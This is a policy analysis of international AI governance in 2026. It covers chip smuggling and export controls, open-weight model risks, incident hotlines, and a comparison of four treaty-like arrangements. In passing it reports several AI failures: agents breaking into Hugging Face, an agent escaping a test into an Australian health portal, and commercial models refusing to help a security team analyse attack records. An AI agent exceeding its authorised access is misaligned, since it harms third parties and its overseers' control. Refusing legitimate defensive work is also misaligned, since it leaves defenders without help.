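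Since 1982, European maritime authorities have coordinated their inspections under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum. They share the results, inspect ships more often if they are registered in countries whose fleets have poor inspection records, and can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. A ship that they detain repeatedly can lose access to all their ports. The share of inspections ending in detention fell from more than 9% in 2000 to below 4% in the mid-2010s. Inspections probably contributed, but shipowners were also replacing old vessels, and the worst ships can move to routes with less demanding ports.

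Members of an AI regime could apply the same rule to data centres seeking to buy their chips and to companies seeking to sell to their customers. A developer from a non-member state would have to prove that it had trained its model within the limits before selling access to it in member states. This would work for commercial services but not for model weights, which can be sent across a border as a file without passing through a customs check.

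### How many chips have leaked

American export controls on AI chips are the largest test so far of whether suppliers can keep hardware from an unwilling outsider. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power. If all those chips were in one place, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under five days, but they are spread among many buyers.

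Epoch AI used two methods to reach this figure. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations, shipments that never arrived and undetected cases. Its central estimate is 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the amount each sells, which gives a central estimate of 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but both methods rely on some of the same press reports.

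Most of the uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling. If the 282,000 that investigators found is 80% of the true total, that total would be about 350,000. If it is only 10%, the total would be about 2.8 million. Neither estimate is discounted for allegations that turn out to be wrong.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the missing chips. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appeared to have 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Both allegations remain unproven. Another smuggler in the database, a college student, moved six chips. If the two large cases are typical, a regime should put most of its effort into comparing what large buyers purchase with what inspectors can count.

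Chip smuggling to China has continued despite the publicity. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024. In September 2026 C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, described routes that were still in use, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. That month Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported a suspicious gap in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

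### Renting what a company cannot buy

A Chinese company could also use restricted chips without smuggling them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies unable to import the best chips could apparently rent time on them in other countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented capacity. Most of that total comes from domestic chipmakers and foreign clouds.

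The US Commerce Department closed part of this gap in November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

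At the speeds assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP but about 39 days for one of 10^24. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop frontier training but too high to enforce the MIRI draft's limit.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the rule deals with obvious ways round it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips also needs a licence, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one. But the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, and the chips that run those systems can also train language models, so somebody would have to check that exempt chips aren't used that way.

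Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse status under American export controls. This is FATF's approach, except that one government writes the list. A single government can act faster than an international body, but a listed country has no neutral forum to contest the decision.

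The rule is too recent to have measurable results. It has already caused a legal dispute, because the bureau claims such rentals have been illegal since 2023, though it never clearly said so. A treaty should state from the start whether renting a chip counts as having one. Otherwise it may punish companies that thought they were complying and miss those that noticed the gap.

### Do controls slow a rival or speed up its chip industry?

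The controls have held back China's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14% of the world total and includes the smuggled and rented chips that the United States is trying to cut off.

The controls have probably also strengthened China's resolve to replace foreign suppliers. When the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. A government that wanted only to maximize its computing power that year would have allowed them. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before the American controls of 2022, so it would have built up its own industry anyway. For now, the controls seem to slow China much more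 than they spur it on, since money and determination have not yet made up for the missing equipment and memory.

The controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking more than Chinese model development. Chinese developers have released models that trail the best American ones by months, despite having far less hardware. More hardware would still let these developers run more copies of their models and more experiments, so the controls may matter more as AI systems take over research.

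American policy has also been inconsistent. As Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a rule of January 2026 made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200, a more capable chip than the H100, to approved buyers in China. Ten months later, the United States told other countries not to rent out similar chips. Allies will find it hard to give up sales for a policy that changes this often, and one advantage of a treaty is that a single government can't rewrite it.

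### How far open models lag behind

Open-weight models are the hardest to contain because their developers release them deliberately and, in most countries, legally. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in tests it ran between January and September 2025. The longer tests covered only a few simulated networks, and the lag could differ for biology. But if the estimates are roughly right, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could be free to download within half a year.

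Open models can also be cheap to run. According to Commey, the institute estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. However, anyone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it. The larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from 2025, runs on one AI chip, but Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 for its Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July 2026.

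Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the developer can't cut off an abuser or repair a faulty safeguard. Skilled users can also remove the safeguards with further training. Chip controls cannot stop a foreign laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. The American rule of November 2026 also removed a control on exporting model weights, but the government had never enforced that control, and it had not covered published weights.

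### Whom withholding delays

The argument for openness is that withholding a model may delay defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. Commey examines this with a mathematical model of three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as foreign intelligence agencies, opportunists with few resources, and defenders such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software. If a developer keeps its weights private, an adversary may still steal them, train an imitation on the model's answers or find a foreign substitute, but a small hospital usually can't.

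In the model's baseline, an adversary has a 61% chance of obtaining a substitute within a year and a defender has a 50% chance. An immediate release would therefore give access to the 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders who would otherwise still lack it at the end of that year, and to nearly all opportunists, who have few other ways to get such a model. If defenders can find substitutes much faster than adversaries, release helps a larger share of adversaries than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, it gives new access to 82% of adversaries and 22% of defenders.

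Commey then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards were best in 44% of them, giving defenders access before a public release in 31%, keeping the model private in 18%, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 7%. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so these percentages are not probabilities. Keeping the model private was best in 32% of combinations with a wider range of inputs and in 8% with a narrower range. It did best when misuse was severe and adversaries were slow to find substitutes.

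Two features of the model limit how well it applies to a treaty. First, the analyst chooses the value for irreversible harm from a release, and a large enough value makes withholding best however quickly adversaries find substitutes. The harm is that large for the small class of AI models that one actor could use to cause a catastrophe. Second, the model covers a single developer's decision while other developers go on publishing. If all the leading developers withheld similar AI models, adversaries would have fewer substitutes, and withholding would delay them for longer. The argument for openness, which is strong against a company that withholds alone, is therefore weaker against a rule that covers every developer.

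Giving defenders early access seems a good compromise only if they can use the time. The table uses Commey's formula to estimate the chance that a defender has its protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. The times are illustrative averages.

| Time defenders need | Time an adversary needs for a substitute | Chance of success with 4 months' early access | With 12 months |
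|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 55% | 74% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 39% | 43% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24% | 43% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 9% | 11% |

Open models lag behind closed ones by about four months, so a closed developer that warned defenders at once could give them roughly the head start shown in the third column. Where defenders are slow and adversaries are fast, as in the last row, extending the head start to a year barely helps.

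Supporters of open-weight models can point to an incident in July 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers, which also kept the evidence private. The incident shows that defenders need a model they control, but it doesn't show that everyone else needs access to the same model. Commey suggests that incident responders could have a vetted private copy, or special access to a commercial model with detailed logging.

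A treaty that exempted most open models could still require independent tests before the release of any model much more capable than those already public. Models that failed would stay private, though tests can miss dangers.

### What members can do after a leak

Even after a model's weights have escaped, anyone using them still needs chips. Cloud companies in member states could refuse to run a model that the regime had declared dangerous, and cut off customers who tried to hide that they were running it. Running Kimi K3 at the recommended scale would take four times as many chips as the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites, so nobody could lawfully do it in secret. But the chips already smuggled into China would be enough for about 10,000 such installations, and this control would not cover a model as small as gpt-oss. Limiting computing power also works only against harm that depends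 on scale, so it can reduce the number of automated attacks but won't stop someone who needs a single correct answer about a pathogen.

Removing a leaked model from public websites is still worthwhile because opportunists depend on easy downloads and may give up if they have to search for a working copy. It won't stop an intelligence agency. Members could agree beforehand on who may order a removal and how quickly websites must act.

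Members can also protect the likely targets. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software flaws found with AI, checks them and passes the most urgent to the government and to operators of critical infrastructure. It has not yet published figures on how quickly anyone repairs the flaws, and a repair works only once users install it. To guard against biological threats, members could stockpile protective equipment and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. These measures help whichever model leaks, and they don't need the cooperation of the state it leaked from.

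Some attacks will happen too fast for a committee to respond. FATF's president said that in Thailand, stolen money can leave the financial system in three to five minutes, while fraud victims take an average of 20 hours to realise they have been defrauded. An attack by AI agents could be as fast. Members should therefore decide in advance who may disconnect a compromised system or suspend a cloud account, and let them act first and justify it afterwards. Non-members should also be able to use members' emergency contacts, since they may be the first to notice that a dangerous model has escaped.

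## Test the arrangements that exist in late 2026

The answers to seven questions show how well an AI arrangement would withstand a defector. What does it limit? Whom does it bind? How would anyone detect a violation, and what would follow? What do members gain, what would they lose by leaving, and how do they deal with outsiders? One weak answer can undo strong answers to the rest. For example, inspections are of little use if violations have no consequences, and a heavy penalty won't deter a state that can leave before the penalty applies.

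By November 2026 governments had set up four notable international arrangements on AI: a Council of Europe treaty, a dialogue between the United States and China, an American-led supply-chain club, and two United Nations bodies. Only the first is a treaty, and it has not entered into force. The White House accord is not counted here because it is between a government and its own companies.

### The Council of Europe's convention

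The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the systems' risks, give people a way to challenge decisions made with AI, and consider banning uses incompatible with human rights.

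By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member. If the remaining four ratifications came in mid-December, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. The requirement does not depend on the signatories' AI industries, so Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino could bring the convention into force without the United States, Britain or Japan.

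Even then, the convention would hardly affect frontier training. It covers AI used by governments and by companies acting for them. Each party declares how it will address the risks from all other companies' AI. Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles to those companies, the EU relies on its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

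An army's secret training run would therefore fall outside the convention, and a company's probably would too. The exception for testing might matter more. An AI agent that escapes a test and enters a health portal, as one did in Australia in 2026, could expose private records, so the convention arguably covers tests that risk such an intrusion.

Each party would report on its own compliance within two years of joining and periodically after that, and would appoint an independent overseer at home. A Conference of the Parties could discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it could not inspect or fine anyone. It could restrict the participation of a state that lost its place in the Council of Europe for seriously violating the organisation's principles, but that is not a penalty for breaking the AI rules.

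A party can give notice to leave at any time without stating a reason, and its exit takes effect between three and four months later. That is close to the four months Finke recommends for a treaty on frontier AI, but a departing state would lose little except its say in the conference.

Joining is harder for the states that matter most. States that helped negotiate the text can sign and ratify it. China did not take part, so it would have to wait until the convention was in force and then receive an invitation, which requires the consent of every party. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a regime that was easy to join and hard to leave, but China would find this convention hard to join and easy to leave.

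The negotiators chose the weak terms deliberately. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes a trade-off between precise duties and wide membership. Many EU governments preferred wide membership, and they gave up little by doing so because the AI Act would bind them anyway. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, wanted flexibility over how to treat companies. Campaign groups warned that the treaty could end up as a statement of principles. The negotiators gave up precise duties, but two years after the treaty opened for signature, it has only one ratification.

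Slow parliaments explain some of the delay. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests another reason: governments improve their reputations by signing, but ratification would start the work of the conference. The conference could gradually turn vague principles into firm expectations, which a government may not want while its competitors remain unbound. Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but has so far worked mainly as a signal.

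The convention could still be the basis for something stronger, since its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. The Vienna Convention led to the Montreal Protocol in this way. A separate protocol on frontier training would be more practical than an amendment, which every party would have to accept. However, the states willing to sign it might not be the ones that train frontier models. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* takes the exemptions as a sign that efforts at the UN may not lead to a binding treaty either. It compares those efforts with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

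### A hotline for AI accidents

At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments would use it to warn each other about dangerous incidents, and would also keep talking about advanced AI. Most of what outsiders know about the arrangement comes from officials' statements.

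The channel is meant to keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it does not limit what either may build. If an American company's agent shut down a Chinese hospital, for example, the Chinese government might assume that the United States had ordered it. A quick, credible message could prevent retaliation.

It was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster. Senior officials were still contacting each other directly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides would use their next meeting to work out how to send warnings and share methods for testing advanced systems.

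That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but did not say what they were. It added that the two presidents discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, which they would need before they could limit it.

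Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more than the November 2024 statement by Xi and Joe Biden, which applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

But neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out. They would have to decide which operations it covers and how much a human has to do. An officer who approves 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. On paper, that could count as human involvement, and foreign inspectors could not easily tell how carefully the officer had looked.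 The understanding also does not limit which models either country trains.

### What has to happen before anyone picks up the phone

Neither government can warn the other about an incident it has not heard of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents. He said they would then need an agreed threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel.

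In the United States, two federal bills that would help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress, according to Lee and Hedlin. Some states have reporting laws. California's gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies also need time to find out what their systems have done. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not work out that they were probably responsible until 20 July. If a company then took the full 15 days to report, a warning could arrive more than three weeks after the attack.

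China's problem is mostly organisational. The government has ample power over companies, but Lee and Hedlin note that oversight of AI is divided among several agencies, including the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, and the main planning commission. China has no central body for testing AI safety. Many of the people with the most technical experience work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records. But officials have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

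The Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia have drafted a framework that could supply some common vocabulary. It classes models as green if they are safe to release in full, yellow if they need staged or restricted access, and red if they should stay private until reviewers have examined them. If both countries used these categories and agreed on which models were red, they could commit to notifying each other about any accident involving a red one.

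A government also has to want to report. Suppose that admitting an incident does it 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and getting caught hiding one does 10. It will report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20%. An agent that breaks into a foreign network probably meets that threshold, because the victim may trace it. A model that nearly escapes from a laboratory probably doesn't, although near-misses may be the more useful warnings. If the two sides could reduce the harm of admitting an incident to 0.5 by keeping reports confidential, reporting would make sense whenever the chance of discovery was above 5%.

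The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 only after Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. By the end of October, a new convention requiring early notice of such accidents was in force. States can evidently agree on reporting rules within months of a shock, but the Soviet Union disclosed this accident because its neighbours could detect it.

Trust is a further obstacle. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Past hotlines have also gone unanswered, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Technical staff might be more likely to answer, since they would have less authority to make a political point by refusing.

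If the channel works, the two countries could add joint tests, regularly share data on serious incidents and eventually exchange information about large training runs. They are much further from agreeing to limits. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, because the United States is ahead in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The US government has shown no wish to slow down. Bessent stressed that cooperation on military safeguards would not stop either side from seeking a technological advantage, and he wants American laboratories to keep their lead.

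### A club built to win

Pax Silica began in December 2025 as an American-led effort to secure the supply chains behind AI. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, its participants after a June 2026 summit were 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that 35 countries signed a declaration on the opportunities of AI at that summit.

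Far fewer signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is about security, on 15 November. The first ten signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to A News.

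The signatories affirm that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines sensitive technologies broadly enough to include chips, chipmaking machines, software, knowledge and probably model weights. One sentence comes close to describing a weakest-link problem: "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all." Five planned working groups will cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and security and resilience.

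The declaration does not provide for inspections, penalties or exit. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* notes that it is not legally binding and provides no money or production capacity. Even its subject is uncertain, because the American government now says "super intelligence" where most people say "artificial intelligence", and according to a footnote, some participants take the first term to mean the second. The EU had already objected to the vague definitions and worried about its freedom to make its own rules.

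In the founding declaration of Pax Silica, members promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Yet the day after Singapore signed, the United States announced an export rule that requires licences for many of the advanced chips shipped there. A state has less reason to accept the burdens of membership if another member can restrict its supplies so quickly.

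Of the four arrangements, Pax Silica offers the best basis for a regime because its participants control most of the chip supply chain. But several important places were missing from the first ten signatories. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced processors, participates but did not sign. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, did not sign either, though it was expected to follow. Malaysia, a major destination for AI chips and a suspected smuggling route, was not among the members The National listed in June.

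Pax Silica's working groups could create a common chip register, share customs data and agree on which buyers need extra checks. If its members also accepted binding duties, Pax Silica would begin to resemble the club that O'Keefe proposes in *Chips for Peace*. But members of that club would also regulate their own frontier developers, which Pax Silica's members have not promised to do. Their agreement to protect their technology from hostile outsiders does not protect anyone from a dangerous model that a member builds.

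This omission follows from the club's purpose. Helberg presented Pax Silica at the Hudson Institute as part of a plan to win the AI race, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as a coalition to compete with China. Governments that joined to win that race would need a strong new reason to restrain their own AI developers.

### Two UN bodies without powers

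The UN General Assembly has created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual dialogue among governments. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering subjects from AI science to security, the economy and human rights. The panel assesses evidence but does not make rules, and a fuller report is due in 2027, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

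Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) summarises the panel's main warning: governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

Governments, companies and researchers discussed these findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Every government had an equal seat, which none of the other arrangements offers. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). This suggests that many states would want access to AI in return for accepting safety rules.

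The dialogue has no power to limit AI, and any monitoring or enforcement would have to come later. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired it, told UN News in an interview republished by allAfrica that frontier developers are basically concentrated in two countries. Other governments cannot restrain those developers without American and Chinese help. In February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members.

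The panel might contribute most by settling facts that a treaty depends on. Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient range from twofold to 60-fold a year, so negotiators could choose whichever estimate suited them. A yearly figure from scientists whom both powers accepted would make it easier to adjust a compute limit. The climate precedent suggests that binding limits could take many years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change started in 1988 and states adopted a framework convention in 1992, but the first binding emission limits took effect only in 2005.

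### The seven answers side by side

| Question | Council of Europe convention | US–China dialogue and channel | Pax Silica and San Francisco Declaration | UN panel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited? | Mainly government uses of AI that threaten rights or democracy | Nothing in training; a vague principle on military decisions | Nothing that members build | Nothing |
| Who is bound? | States that ratify, once it is in force | Two governments, politically | Ten initial signatories, politically | Nobody |
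| How are violations detected? | Parties' own reports and domestic overseers | No agreed method | No agreed method | No rules to violate |
| What follows? | Discussion and recommendations | Nothing agreed | Nothing agreed | Nothing |
| What do members gain? | Reputation and a say in how to read the text | Warning of accidents | Coordination and a promise to try to share technology | Shared evidence and an equal seat |
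| What does leaving cost? | Three to four months' notice | Some goodwill | Possibly access to technology | Almost nothing |
| What about outsiders? | Help to comply, but late joiners need every party's consent | No provision | Members try to keep sensitive technology from hostile actors | Every government can take part |

None of the four arrangements would stop a state from training a dangerous model or reliably reveal that it had done so. The most serious consequence in the table is that a state leaving Pax Silica might lose technology, and even that depends more on decisions in Washington than on the club's rules.

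### Normal first steps, or the start of two blocs

Arms control often begins with arrangements this weak. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Several experts VOA interviewed see the AI channel as a similar beginning. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expects no major breakthrough soon but thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

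The history is encouraging about the direction, but the pace would be a problem. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP after nine years, or about nine days on 16 H100s. By then, limits on large data centres would do little to control such models.

Governments can also move faster. In August 1963, less than two months after the hotline agreement, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad. An early AI agreement could likewise cover only the largest training sites, which satellites can usually find, and leave smaller ones until verification improved. But the three governments had wanted a test ban for years, and neither Washington nor Beijing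 has said it wants a limit on training.

Critics of exclusive clubs worry that each bloc will harden, making a universal regime less likely. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said it did not mean to isolate any one country. In July 2025, China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

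In the earlier example of 20 states, membership costs 6 and a state wants to join once 13 others have. If a rival power offers each state that stays outside the club benefits worth 8, such as cheap chips and open models, a state will join only after 17 others have. If those benefits are worth more than 13, it will never join. China's offer only has to make up the difference for states that dislike the club's rules, without matching everything the American club has.

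Past clubs have sometimes admitted new members. Seven Western countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to restrict exports of missile parts, and Russia joined in 1995. China applied in 2004, but the members have never admitted it. The United States can still cooperate with China while competing with it, since the two governments continued their talks on AI incidents in the same week that the United States tightened its chip controls.

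The view that these arrangements are first steps seems right for the channel and the UN panel, which give neither power a lead and could supply warnings and facts to a later treaty. It is less convincing for Pax Silica, which could become either the core of a regime or one side of a divided world. Its founding declaration reserves its benefits for "trusted partners" but gives no criteria for becoming one. Members could reduce the risk of division by publishing the conditions on which any state, including China, might join.
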